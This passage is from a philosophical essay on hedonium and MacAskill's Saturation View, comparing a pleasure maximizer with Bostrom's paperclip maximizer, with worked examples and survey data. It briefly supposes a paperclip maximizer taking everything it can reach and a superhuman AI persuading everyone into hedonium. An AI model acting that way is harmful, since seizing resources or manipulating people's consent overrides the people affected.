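MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of experience that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the center is the only type that is barely good or bad. An experience of an outer type divides its well-being equally among its own cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally. Brightness is *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), every cell has a cap of 1, and the world's value is the sum over the nine cells.

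Suppose a civilization can produce 90 units of well-being. If it puts them all into a type in the middle of one side, six cells receive 15 units each, and the world is worth

6 × 15/16 = 5.625.

If it divides the 90 units equally among the eight outer types, each type gets 11.25 units. A corner type spreads its share over four cells and a side type over six, so the corner cells end up with an intensity of about 6.56, the side cells with 11.25 and the center with 18.75. The world is then worth

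4 × 0.868 + 4 × 0.918 + 0.949 ≈ 8.09.

| Where the 90 units go | Cells that light up | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One corner type | 4 | 3.83 |
| One side type | 6 | 5.63 |
| All eight outer types | 9 | 8.09 |

The grid also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Barely good experiences light only the center cell, so a world with nothing else is worth less than 1, however many it contains. A world of varied and excellent experiences can approach 9.

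But the uniform world still achieves about 70 percent of the varied world's value, which is far from worthless. With unlimited well-being, it would approach 6 out of 9. The result depends on how coarse the grid is, because with only nine types, any one of them covers a large part of the landscape.

### How much value uniform hedonium keeps

In the full theory, MacAskill assumes that each experience reaches only a tiny area of the landscape. He thinks a world near the maximum value would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If the landscape has 10²⁴ equal regions and hedonium reaches only one, a world of nothing but hedonium can never achieve more than one part in 10²⁴ of the maximum.

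However, no civilization may have the resources to come near the maximum, so we should compare hedonium with what else the same resources could produce. MacAskill also proposes that copies add value almost in proportion to their number until there are a great many of them. As an illustration, he suggests that it might take 10³⁶ copies to bring a region halfway to its cap. Suppose each copy holds one unit of pleasure, and a region with *x* units achieves *x*/(*x* + 10³⁶) of its cap. Suppose also that hedonium yields a thousand times as much pleasure as a varied future, which spreads its pleasure thinly across the landscape. The table measures value in units of one region's cap.

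| Units of pleasure the resources yield as hedonium | Uniform hedonium | Varied future | Hedonium of very many kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10³⁹ | About 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10⁴⁵ | About 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

With 10³⁶ units, uniform hedonium is 500 times as good as the varied future, but with 10⁴⁵ it is only a millionth as good. The Saturation View can therefore imply that an optimized-pleasure future is far better than the alternative or that it is nearly worthless, depending on how quickly a region saturates. Nobody knows how quickly that happens, and it isn't clear how anyone could find out.

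The last column is harder for critics of hedonium to accept. A builder who accepted the Saturation View could make countless kinds of bliss, each in an isolated mind that needs few resources. If the other kinds took about as many resources as the first, this universe would be a thousand times as good as the varied future at every size in the table, even though it would contain no friendships, projects or societies. The Saturation View counts against monoculture, but a critic who objects to lives without knowledge or love also needs an objective-list theory. She could hold that experiences of understanding or friendship are better than bare bliss, or that they occupy regions of the landscape that bare bliss can't reach.

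MacAskill points out that even an extremely diverse civilization of joyful people would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if human-like experiences make up a small part of the range of possible experiences. Nonhuman minds might account for most of the rest.

### Who benefits from variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. He argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody, even though the universe becomes more diverse.

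MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person. A strict ban on such claims would also exclude any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life also accepts less than the best available experience at some moments, and this is not objectionable if the life as a whole is richer. This second reply persuades only people willing to treat different lives like moments of one life.

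Chappell gives total utilitarians a reason to be careful with Thornley's objection. They count an empty galaxy as a loss, so they already accept that a world can be worse without being worse for anyone. They can still insist that only someone's well-being makes a world better, whereas variety is a relation between people that might go unnoticed by all of them.

Another reader denies that the people in Homogeneity are well off. If everyone is a copy of one person, the friends and spouses that person remembers don't exist, so the copies live in something like Nozick's experience machine. On desire and objective-list theories, their lives are much worse for it. If the copies instead know the truth, they live in a dull world where they never meet anyone different. Either way, the people in Variety are better off, so we can prefer Variety without valuing variety for its own sake.

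MacAskill doesn't address this objection in his replies to readers. It is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't apply to hedonium, which has no beliefs about friends and so cannot be deceived about them. A builder could also avoid the deception by copying a whole community with its relationships intact. A reader of MacAskill's follow-up post suggests that a universe of copies of one improved Earth is not obviously worse than a more diverse one. On the Saturation View, those copies would be much better than uniform hedonium, because each kind of experience on that Earth would cover its own region of the space of possible experiences.

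### Who draws the landscape

To apply the theory, someone has to decide which experiences are similar. If the landscape is coarse, copies of one rich life may cover most of it, while if it is very fine, every trivial difference between two lives counts as something new. For now, MacAskill treats the distances between experiences as mathematical devices chosen to give plausible verdicts, and leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support them.

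This makes it hard to use the theory as evidence against hedonium. If we set the distances so that a universe of bliss scores badly, we have only built our initial judgment into the score. Chappell sees a similar danger in fitting a curve to our intuitions, but thinks it reasonable to adjust principles and judgments until they agree.

To block the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill has to assume that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the range of possible experiences. A commenter on *The Saturation View* sees no reason why they should be less diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill answers that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, may not exist in a barely good form. But this defense works only for single experiences. A life can contain the full range of joys and still be barely worth living if it contains almost as much misery. Because he counts experiences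 and not lives, MacAskill accepts that enough of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a world of excellent ones, and says he doesn't find this repugnant. Counting lives instead would raise another problem, because it would give us reason to help people with unusual lives before worse-off people with ordinary ones.

The intuition that Variety is better supports diminishing returns but not an upper limit on value. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why value should level off completely when a logarithm, which rises ever more slowly but has no limit, would also favor variety. MacAskill needs the limit to avoid fanaticism and the Repugnant Conclusion, so people who aren't troubled by those have less reason to accept it.

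### When familiar joy and suffering hardly count

A ceiling on the value of identical experiences also leads to strange results. One reader imagines a world in which a great many people have lived in perfect bliss, but nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it. Giving one person a single M&M could then be better than giving the same bliss to any number of additional people.

The arithmetic supports the reader. With *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), adding a million units of well-being to a region that already has a million raises its value by about 0.0000005. Adding a pleasure of 0.001 units to an empty region raises its value by almost 0.001, about 2,000 times as much. MacAskill can lower the caps on trivial pleasures or make saturation set in later, but as long as there is a limit, some large addition of familiar bliss will count for less than a slight pleasure of a new kind.

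If the theory treats suffering the same way, another million units of a familiar torture also subtract less value than the M&M adds. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his theory. The problem could also affect real animals. Chappell notes that if most hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, his diversity principle makes their total suffering less bad than we would expect, a result he finds disconcerting.

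MacAskill could instead add up suffering without limit. But then enough lives very slightly worse than nothing would outweigh a billion galaxies of bliss, and so would a tiny chance of a large enough number of them. He could also set the limit on badness much further from zero than the limit on goodness, but then some amount of varied suffering would be too bad for any amount of good to outweigh. He suggests that readers who doubt that varied tortures are worse than uniform ones could treat all suffering as a single type. That would remove the preference for uniform torture, but additional suffering would still count for less and less if its total badness had a limit.

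He argues that this problem affects every theory that puts a limit on badness and requires maximizing expected value. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can act and add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. With a low enough limit, the trillion lives hardly change the total, so acting maximizes expected value. This shows that the problem is widespread, but it also gives anyone who finds the result intolerable a reason to reject limits altogether.

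An infinite universe makes the difficulty worse. If every kind of experience already exists infinitely many times, each kind already contributes all the value it can, and nothing anyone does can improve the world. Bostrom rejected Unification partly because it would make our actions pointless in this way. MacAskill prefers to solve the problem by measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy experience still makes the world better by an infinitely small amount.

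Even in a finite universe, the theory makes the value of what we create depend on what exists elsewhere. MacAskill thinks this would rarely matter, since alien experiences probably lie far from ours in the landscape. But if other civilizations had already put far more into every region than we could add, the theory would again come close to a plain sum, as a theory that caps each good does. We might then do best to build a monoculture of whichever good experience the others had most neglected.

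### Variety as a target for planners

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that Variety is better but argues that MacAskill misunderstands why. On its account, people discover what is worth wanting by living differently, arguing and changing their minds, as John Stuart Mill held when he defended "experiments in living". A theorist who maps all possible experiences in advance assumes knowledge that only those people could acquire. The essay cites Karl Popper's argument that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. In its view, variety is a by-product of free people developing in their own ways, and making it a target is a mistake.

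This is a serious objection to using MacAskill's landscape to plan a civilization. It is weaker against his comparison of Variety with Homogeneity, which stipulates how good every life is and so leaves nothing to discover. The essay also explains the value of variety by what it helps people discover, which is one of the explanations MacAskill was trying to resist. On this account, a civilization that had finished exploring and knew which life was best would have no further reason to live in many ways.

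Freedom would not guarantee variety either. MacAskill imagines future beings who each try to make their own lives as good as possible and all sensibly choose the same life, without any planner imposing it. If they value variety for its own sake, they have a reason to agree that different groups will live differently, even though some will then have slightly worse lives. They have no reason to change anything if they valued variety only as a way of finding the best life.

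## The comparison between maximizing pleasure and maximizing paperclips

Nick Bostrom popularized the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. Given enough power, it would turn everything it could reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. Some critics of classical utilitarianism say a hedonium maximizer would be the same kind of agent, but one that copies a different pattern.

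The comparison conflates three charges against maximizing pleasure, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that a pleasure maximizer, like a paperclip maximizer, wants a single pattern repeated everywhere. The second is that pleasure cut off from anyone's life may be as arbitrary a goal as paperclips. The third is that both maximizers would take everything from those who disagree.

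### One pattern repeated everywhere

In *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith observes that the paperclip maximizer, nicknamed Clippy, looks a lot like a total utilitarian, since each wants only to cover the universe with one highly optimized pattern. He asks whether the choice of pattern matters. Human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms for almost any such pattern, so an agent that cares only about its pattern has a reason to take them apart.

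Many other goals have this form. Yudkowsky denies that human values are simple, but he too hopes to fill the galaxies with what he calls "Fun", and Carlsmith wonders whether this would be "tiny-molecular-Fun". Someone who wanted as many good human lives as possible might design the best planet-sized society and copy it. An agent whose sole aim was to prevent torture everywhere would also pursue one simple goal without limit, but hardly anyone would think that goal as pointless as making paperclips.

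A paperclip maximizer would still be wasting the universe if it made a billion different designs of paperclip. Repetition is a fault only if later copies add less value than earlier ones, as they do on the Saturation View but not on the total view.

### Pleasure as a stand-in for happy lives

Critics who object to the content of the goal need to show that pleasure by itself isn't worth copying. One argument starts from the fact that, at present, only living beings feel pleasure. These beings last through time, and many remember, learn and make plans. To increase pleasure, we have to improve their lives, so people who aim at pleasure and people who aim at happy lives do much the same things.

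Technology could separate the two aims. Suppose a man is about to propose to his girlfriend. An engineer could simulate his state of mind at that moment, then his experience of hearing her say yes, and run the scene in a loop. If the scene lasts five minutes and the relationship has lasted three years, simulating his side of the relationship once would take as much computing as running the scene about 315,000 times. The loop would contain an enormous amount of joy but no courtship or marriage.

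Companionship might disappear for a similar reason. An online game slows down when a hundred players gather in one place, because it has to track how each player's actions affect what the others see, which involves 4,950 pairs of players. If the players stay far apart, each one's computer only needs to exchange data with the server. Simulated people who knew one another would likewise have to represent one another, which takes more computing than representing trees and rocks. A builder might therefore produce more total pleasure with the same computing power by simulating many solitary Robinson Crusoes instead of one lively town, even if each Crusoe was less happy than the townspeople.

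The most efficient pleasure might be that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, rather than any human pleasure. If so, a hedonist should want that moment repeated throughout the universe. People who find this prospect worthless may conclude that they had always cared about happy lives rather than pleasure as such, and that pleasure was a good proxy only while the two occurred together.

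A hedonist could answer that hedonium might have to consist of something like lives. Perhaps only a conscious being can feel pleasure, and only a being with beliefs, plans and a sense of its own past can be conscious.

Critics reply with an analogy to an economist who says that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits that we should stop trying to raise it if it ever diverged from welfare. She has conceded that GDP isn't what fundamentally matters, even if the two never diverge. Similarly, a hedonist who needs facts about consciousness to rule out the butterfly universe has conceded that it would be a bad outcome. Critics add that our values shouldn't depend on disputed facts about what consciousness requires, and that if we think pleasure is valuable only as part of a life, we should say so directly.

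The paperclip analogy works against hedonists who want to avoid the butterfly universe, but not against those who accept it. Hedonists who accept it can say that happy lives are a proxy for pleasure, which is what matters.

The argument is a stronger objection to how some hedonists describe the future. If they win support by describing trillions of happy people, they are relying on the appeal of lives that maximizing pleasure would probably replace.

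Some hedonists expect the best future to be much richer than endless butterflies, because they think a mind's capacity for pleasure grows faster than the computing it uses. If pleasure rose with the square of computing, one mind with ten units of computing would feel 100 units of pleasure, while ten minds with one unit each would feel 10 in total. Someone maximizing pleasure would then build a few immense minds, perhaps connected to one another and still growing. Nobody knows whether pleasure increases this way. A hedonist who would prefer the immense minds even if pleasure didn't increase this way is in the same position as the economist.

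The hedonist could instead revise her theory so that pleasure counts only within something like a life. But she would need a reason for this condition, and the reason would probably be that something about lives other than pleasure is valuable.

### Who the pleasure is good for

Hedonists can answer the charge that their goal is arbitrary more directly, by saying that pleasure matters to the one who feels it, while paperclips matter to nothing. Turning a mind's bliss into agony makes that mind much worse off, but a paperclip is no worse off for being bent out of shape.

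*Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (Lee 2025) supports this contrast by arguing that being conscious is what makes something able to be better or worse off. Lee points out that it seems out of place to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* imagines God offering to let you keep the ability to process information without any inner experience. You would then be a complicated automaton instead of a simple one, which isn't what anyone wants from a good life.

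Lee's theory explains why a universe of paperclips contains nobody who is well off, but not how well off a blissful mind would be. He treats which beings have well-being and what raises it as separate questions, and allows that some conscious beings might always have a well-being of zero. A desire theorist could say that a mind in objectless bliss is such a being, because it wants nothing.

"Matters to" is also ambiguous. Something can matter to a being in the sense that it is good for that being, or in the sense that the being cares about it. Objectless bliss matters to nobody in the second sense, whereas paperclips would matter a great deal to a conscious paperclip maximizer. The hedonist therefore needs the first sense, and must claim that bliss can be good for a mind that doesn't care about it. Her opponents dispute that claim, but the dispute doesn't arise for paperclips themselves,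 which have no experiences and no good of their own.

*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* considers what follows if we call a being happy whenever its reward function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, is satisfied. A paperclip maximizer would then be happy whenever it made paperclips, and an electrical switch with positions labeled "pleasure" and "pain" would be happy in the "pleasure" position. Few people would care about filling the universe with switches in that position. But this is an objection to reward satisfaction as a poor measure of pleasure. It doesn't apply to hedonium, which by definition feels good, because nothing in the example suggests that the switch feels anything.

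The essay's solution is to value other beings' experiences to the extent that they resemble human ones. One commenter objects that a species without love or humor could use the same rule to dismiss human love and humor, and would be missing something. The author replies that a world without humor seems acceptable and that nobody could show that such a species was objectively wrong. The commenter then asks about aliens who can't feel anything like torture and so see nothing bad in the torture of humans. This case is harder for the rule because most people who reject objective values still think that what the victims feel matters, however unfamiliar it is to the aliens.

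*Hedonium is AI alignment* makes a related point with *Homo futuris*, a smarter and happier species into which humans might gradually evolve over a million years. Most people would care how its members fared, even though they weren't human. The example shows that we needn't limit our concern to our own species, but not that bliss would keep its value if everything else in their minds disappeared.

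Some hedonists argue that any intelligent being that fully understood bliss would want to create it, so a paperclip maximizer that discovered bliss would abandon paperclips. But an AI could predict everything happy people do, and explain why they value happiness, without being moved by it. If understanding a feeling required sharing its motivation, we couldn't understand a mind that found paperclips wonderful without wanting to make them too. Hedonists can drop this claim and still distinguish pleasure from paperclips, because their answer depends on who benefits from pleasure, not on who could be persuaded to produce it.

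### When nobody lasts long enough to benefit

Her answer assumes that the bliss in hedonium is good for someone. If each experience lasts an instant and leaves no memory, perhaps nobody persists long enough to benefit.

Lee distinguishes two versions of his theory. On the version he concentrates on, a being can have well-being if it has the capacity for consciousness. On a more radical version, it has well-being only while it is conscious, so a person in dreamless sleep would temporarily have none. Neither version sets a minimum lifespan, so a mind that existed for one second in bliss could have well-being on both.

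Pain gives us a further reason not to require that a mind persist for an experience to be good or bad for it. If someone built a mind that existed for one second in agony, we wouldn't excuse him on the grounds that the mind was gone too soon to be harmed. If a second of agony can be bad for such a mind, it is hard to see why a second of bliss couldn't be good for one.

Creating such a mind is still different from helping someone who already exists. Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that we can't want a merely possible person to exist for that person's own sake, because there is no particular person to want it for. We can only want it in a more impersonal way, perhaps for the sake of the world. This makes the hedonist sound more like the paperclip maximizer, since both want the world to contain more of something. But most inhabitants of the varied future don't exist yet either, so its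 defenders have the same problem.

Hedonists can answer that maximizing pleasure differs from maximizing paperclips because someone benefits from the pleasure. This answer would fail if pleasure could occur without anyone to feel it, and some critics suspect that engineers might learn to produce such pleasure. A hedonist who still valued it would have to say that it was good without being good for anyone, perhaps by appealing to Sinhababu's claim that goodness is part of what pleasure is like. Many philosophers deny that an experience could exist without a subject, and if they are right, the problem can't arise.

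### People as containers for pleasure

Even if every pleasure has a subject, a utilitarian might care only about the pleasure. The philosopher Peter Singer said that on the total view, sentient beings are like containers of something valuable, and it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. Chappell thinks the objection that utilitarianism treats beings as mere containers succeeds against some forms of the theory, but that utilitarians can avoid those forms.

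Chappell's first distinction concerns why pleasure is good. On the view he calls welfarism, pleasure is good because it is good for the individuals who feel it. If Bob is in agony, what Chappell calls a utility fundamentalist wants to relieve his pain because she wants less pain in the universe, and any good this does Bob is a side effect. Chappell finds this attitude perverse, and describes its real goal as "patterning the universe with a particular class of experiences". That description would fit Clippy if we replaced experiences with paperclips.

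To show the difference between a welfarist and a utility fundamentalist, Chappell imagines that both utilitarians become convinced that Bob's pain is somehow good for him. The welfarist would no longer have her reason to relieve it, but the utility fundamentalist would still want it gone.

A hedonist can therefore build hedonium out of concern for the minds in it, which Clippy could never feel for paperclips. Chappell's distinction improves the hedonist's motives, but it doesn't change what she would build. Hedonists think pleasure is always good for whoever feels it, so the two kinds of hedonist will rank every future the same way, provided that every pleasure has a subject.

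Chappell also considers whether utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. In his example, Connie has enough antidote to save only one of two poison victims. Saving either would produce the same total well-being, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake, because she values only the total. A better utilitarian would value each victim's well-being separately. She would feel torn, and whichever victim she saved, she would regret the other's death for that person's sake.

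It is less clear how anyone could feel torn between two identical flashes of bliss. Chappell says he is indifferent between equally pleasant massages of his left and right feet, because he values such pleasures only as parts of a total. If one lasting mind feels all the flashes, a builder could value them in the same way and still value the mind for itself. If each flash belongs to a different mind, Chappell's approach allows the builder to value each mind separately, but only their location distinguishes them. Treating minds as containers for pleasure would come much more naturally in a universe of hedonium than in a varied future, where losing each person would mean losing something different.

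Chappell suggests that utilitarians should also count it as bad in itself when death cuts short someone's plans. This would give them a reason not to replace people with slightly happier substitutes. A strict hedonist couldn't accept the suggestion, because a thwarted plan isn't a displeasure. The suggestion also wouldn't necessarily protect people from a hedonium maximizer. If each of eight billion deaths counted as a loss of a million units of pleasure, the total would be 8 × 10¹⁵ units, and even one galaxy of hedonium might produce far more.

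### Taking everything from those who disagree

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two worries about paperclip maximizers. One is that they would kill everyone and take what belongs to others. The other is that they would use the universe's resources for something worthless. To separate these worries, he imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and spend their own money filling their garages and backyards with neatly sorted boxes of them. A liberal society would tolerate the sect, as it tolerates stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music.

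A utilitarian ranking of worlds is less tolerant because it also depends on what people do with their own property. An hour with a stamp collection counts as a loss because the same resources could produce more pleasure as hedonium. Carlsmith calls preferences about how other people use what is properly theirs "meddling preferences". A hedonist can have them without acting on them, but if she thinks she should always bring about the best available world, she has no direct reason to hold back.

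Carlsmith then supposes that the sect, without breaking any law, becomes richer and more powerful than everyone else combined. Other people keep large, secure territories, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. He considers this a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from mass murder, more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded.

If a peaceful group filled only unclaimed galaxies with hedonium instead of paperclips, most of the objection about conduct would not apply to it, even though existing people may have some claim to those galaxies. The objection would apply to someone who killed her neighbors to make room for a varied future, although she wanted better things than Clippy does.

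| Builder | Repeats one pattern | Makes something with a good of its own | Takes from those who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hedonium maximizer | Yes | Yes, according to hedonists | Yes |
| Ruthless builder of a varied future | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peaceful lovers of paperclips | Yes | No | No |
| Peaceful builders of hedonium | Yes | Yes, according to hedonists | No |

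Carlsmith thinks Clippy lacks niceness, which involves giving some weight to what other agents want just because they want it. He rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists, and he thinks stopping torture can justify interfering in other people's territory. But if someone woke up in a civilization of peaceful paperclip makers with no suffering and very little happiness, Carlsmith thinks that person should mostly leave them alone, even if they much preferred joy to paperclips.

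A strict hedonist would find it hard to accept paperclip factories, because each one uses matter that could be used to create bliss. Carlsmith himself doesn't think respect for boundaries is enough for a good future. Everyone could obey the law while love, beauty and even consciousness disappeared, so people who care about these things also need enough power to preserve them.

Chappell expects that, in practice, hedonists who take moral uncertainty seriously would not replace rich, happy lives with hedonium, so we can find their theory worrying without worrying much about the people who hold it. A hedonist believes that pleasure is the only good, and she can take seriously the possibility that she is wrong. The paperclip maximizer has no such reason for restraint, because it wants paperclips without believing that they are good and so can't wonder whether it is mistaken.

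This kind of restraint depends on doubt about hedonism. One hedonist who agrees with Chappell offers a stronger reason for it. He regards everyone working for a good long-term future as a partner, and says he wouldn't impose a future the others rejected even if he were certain that hedonism was true. He holds this commitment because he is also nice in Carlsmith's sense, not because he is a hedonist.

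## What existing people want done with the universe

A hedonist who won't impose a future that others reject needs to know which futures they would reject and how much their objections matter. Many people now alive would hate for the universe to be turned into hedonium. They might object even if it happened billions of light-years away and long after they died, when they could no longer feel anything about it.

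Existing people's objection to hedonium could count against it in three ways. Frustrating people's preferences might make their lives worse. People might have claims, such as property rights, that limit what others may do. Or their dislike might be evidence that hedonium has little value. Each can hold without the others. For example, a woman may have a right to keep her house even if she would be happier elsewhere, and her refusal to sell is little evidence that the house is beautiful.

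### Whether distant galaxies affect anyone's well-being

Under hedonism, hedonium could harm people who died before it was built only if the prospect had upset them. Desire theory could also count it as a harm that their preference against hedonium was frustrated. But many desire theorists exclude some desires because of cases like Parfit's wish that a sick stranger recover. In a similar case, he meets a woman on a train, comes to want her ambitions to succeed, and never sees her again. Her success years later doesn't seem to benefit him. The fate of a galaxy in ten billion years seems at least as remote from the life of someone who objects to hedonium.

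The objector might answer that she wants to live in a universe that never becomes hedonium, and that this desire is about her own life. Parfit rejects a similar reply. He imagines an exile who can't contact his children and says he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. If one of them dies in an avalanche without his knowing, Parfit thinks a theory restricted to desires about one's own life should say that the exile's life is no worse. He compares the case to cutting his own cheek while shaving. The cut makes it true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

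A second exile has a better complaint. He tried hard to give his children a good start, but their lives go badly, partly because of his mistakes. Parfit thinks this makes the exile's own life worse, even if he never finds out, because he wanted to be a successful parent. The same would be true if the children's troubles began after his death, since death only guarantees that he won't learn of them. By the same reasoning, hedonium could harm someone who had spent her career trying to secure a varied future. This complaint is available to few of the world's eight billion people, because few have made distant galaxies their project.

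The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a different reason for setting such preferences aside. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he called a preference personal if it concerns what the person holding it will enjoy, and external if it concerns what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theater, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their votes along with the swimmers', each swimmer's interest gets extra weight because other people favor it, which Dworkin called double counting. He worried more about prejudice, since counting a racist's preferences would give some people less because others despise them.

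Most preferences about distant galaxies are what Dworkin calls external preferences, meaning that they concern other people's lives rather than one's own. This includes a hedonist's wish that the galaxies be full of bliss. Dworkin's rule against counting external preferences would therefore exclude those of both hedonists and their opponents, leaving only what the galaxies' inhabitants wanted for themselves. But he was writing about citizens who already exist, whereas here the choice determines who the inhabitants will be. His argument would answer the objection that existing people don't want hedonium, but it doesn't give us a reason to build it.

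### Eight billion objections against astronomical bliss

Suppose that remote preferences do affect well-being. Bostrom estimates that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives are at stake in the long-term future. If the varied future contained that many good lives and hedonium were only 1 percent better, choosing hedonium would add as much well-being as 10⁵⁶ good lives. If all eight billion people now alive objected, and overriding each objection did as much harm as losing ten good lives, the total harm would equal the loss of 8 × 10¹⁰ good lives. The gain would be about 10⁴⁵ times as large. Divided among 20 billion galaxies, it would be 5 × 10⁴⁵ lives per galaxy, so converting a single galaxy would outweigh all the objections combined.

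This result assumes the total view, with identical minds counted in full. It also assumes that the minds in hedonium have well-being, which on desire theory requires that they want their bliss. And it assumes that no single frustrated preference is astronomically bad for the person who has it.

The same preferences can settle the matter on person-affecting views. These views, described in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), hold that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. If nobody can be better off existing than never existing, creating a blissful mind does not make the world better. Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If he is right, the 10⁵⁶ lives' worth of bliss should not be counted, which leaves only existing people's objections.

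| Which desires affect well-being | Total view | Only existing people's well-being counts |
|---|---|---|
| All desires, however remote | Hedonium is better | Hedonium is worse |
| Only desires about one's own life | Hedonium is better | Nearly equal; worse for people who made the future their project |

An objector needs almost complete neutrality about new minds to reach the right-hand column. If a new mind's well-being counts for a fraction *f* of an existing person's, the two sides balance when

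*f* × 10⁵⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁰,

so *f* is 8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Someone who thought a new mind mattered a billionth as much as an existing person would still find that the gain outweighed the objections by about 10³⁶ to 1.

The public doesn't seem to be neutral about new people. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked 369 Americans to rate the addition of one person to a world, on a scale where 4 meant no better or worse and 7 meant much better. Adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64 on average, and adding one to a world of ten billion people scored 4.74. So most existing people may reject neutrality, the view that would make their objections decisive.

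### Consent and property

Rights can protect people even when overriding those rights would produce more good. Some people think a universe of hedonium would clearly be better than a varied one but still think nobody may convert existing people into it by force. On their view, owners decide what happens to their property, even if someone else would put it to better use, and this applies above all to people's own bodies.

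A strict hedonist can treat such rights only as useful rules. Respecting property usually makes people happier, but if a builder can produce far more happiness by ignoring property rights, the hedonist has no reason to respect them. Some defenders of hedonium add that people's refusals aren't free choices, because evolution made animals resist death and reproduce even when their lives are miserable. They argue that letting every creature refuse would continue the misery, and they compare conversion to putting down an incurably ill pet.

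The comparison is weak because most adults, unlike a pet, could understand the choice. The claim about evolution would invalidate consent to anything, since every preference, including one for hedonium, has causes that the person didn't choose. One defender suggests letting all existing beings choose and converting only those born later. But a child born the day after the deadline would have as strong a claim to refuse as her older sister.

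A builder with a superhuman AI might avoid force by persuading everybody. But if the AI could talk people into anything, their agreement would be weak evidence that they wanted hedonium.

Rights over bodies and homes don't extend to unowned galaxies. If people could veto any use they hated, hedonists could block the varied future just as its supporters could block hedonium. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, could block both. An alternative is to divide the galaxies equally. With 20 billion galaxies and eight billion people, each person would get two and a half. A hedonist could convert hers to hedonium, and her neighbors' only complaint would be that they disliked how she used her own property. This division would be fair to existing people but would leave out future minds, who have the most to gain or lose.

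### What surveys have asked

No large survey appears to have covered hedonium directly. The closest is Inglis's question about connecting everyone to a pure-pleasure machine, which very few respondents favored. That question was about what would happen to people, so we can't infer from the answers how respondents would feel about turning distant, unused matter into hedonium.

Several surveys have asked how many happy people there should be. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues recruited Americans online and kept 789 who passed their checks. About half of them compared pairs of civilizations, each lasting millions of years, in which everyone's life was full of "bliss and joy". One civilization in each pair had ten times as many people as the other. On the total view, the larger one is much better. On average, respondents preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion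 to ten billion. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* notes that the median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million.

*The long-term future*, a survey of 403 college-educated Americans, found the same reluctance. Asked to choose between one billion and ten billion equally happy people in every generation, respondents averaged 3.56 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher scores favored the larger population. Of the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller civilization, 25 mentioned resources and 22 mentioned crowding, although they had been told that neither would be a problem. These respondents may not have believed this. But 125 people had no preference, and some of them may have thought that the extra happy people added nothing.

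Respondents were more favorable toward settling space, giving an average score of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that they hoped humanity would spread to other solar systems. Among the 75 who strongly agreed, 35 cited discovery or fulfilling humanity's potential, 28 cited survival, and only one cited more people getting to exist. These answers suggest that people want to settle space for adventure and safety, neither of which hedonium would provide. The support may be inflated, because all respondents had just read a passage arguing for a large population and the settlement of space.

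*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the largest sample, 14,866 people who took an open online survey that accompanied physicist Max Tegmark's book about AI. When asked what a future civilization should strive for, about a third of respondents ranked "minimizing suffering" highest, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble the public.

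Concern about suffering could even favor hedonium over the varied future. In a pilot study of 172 people described by the Center for Reducing Suffering, respondents wanted, on average, about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. A varied future in which 2 percent of people were unhappy would fall short of that ratio, while hedonium would meet it because nobody in it suffers. The study asked only about worlds of 10 to 1,000 people, so applying its results to whole galaxies is a large extrapolation.

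All of these answers are weak evidence about what is valuable. The research proposal *Preferences for the long-term future* warns that framing effects and scope neglect could distort people's judgments about options on an astronomical scale. Scope neglect is a failure to respond to differences in size. For example, a person who can't picture ten billion lives may treat them much like one billion.

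In an essay reproduced by Qualia Computing, the philosopher David Pearce suggests that hedonium appeals to almost no one partly because people imagine turning into it and ceasing to exist as themselves. He points out that people rarely complain about losing their sense of self during an orgasm. To the extent that fear of losing oneself explains the dislike, the dislike is poor evidence against hedonium made from matter that was never part of anyone. It would help to ask people separately about turning into hedonium and about making it from other matter.

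### Keeping the Milky Way

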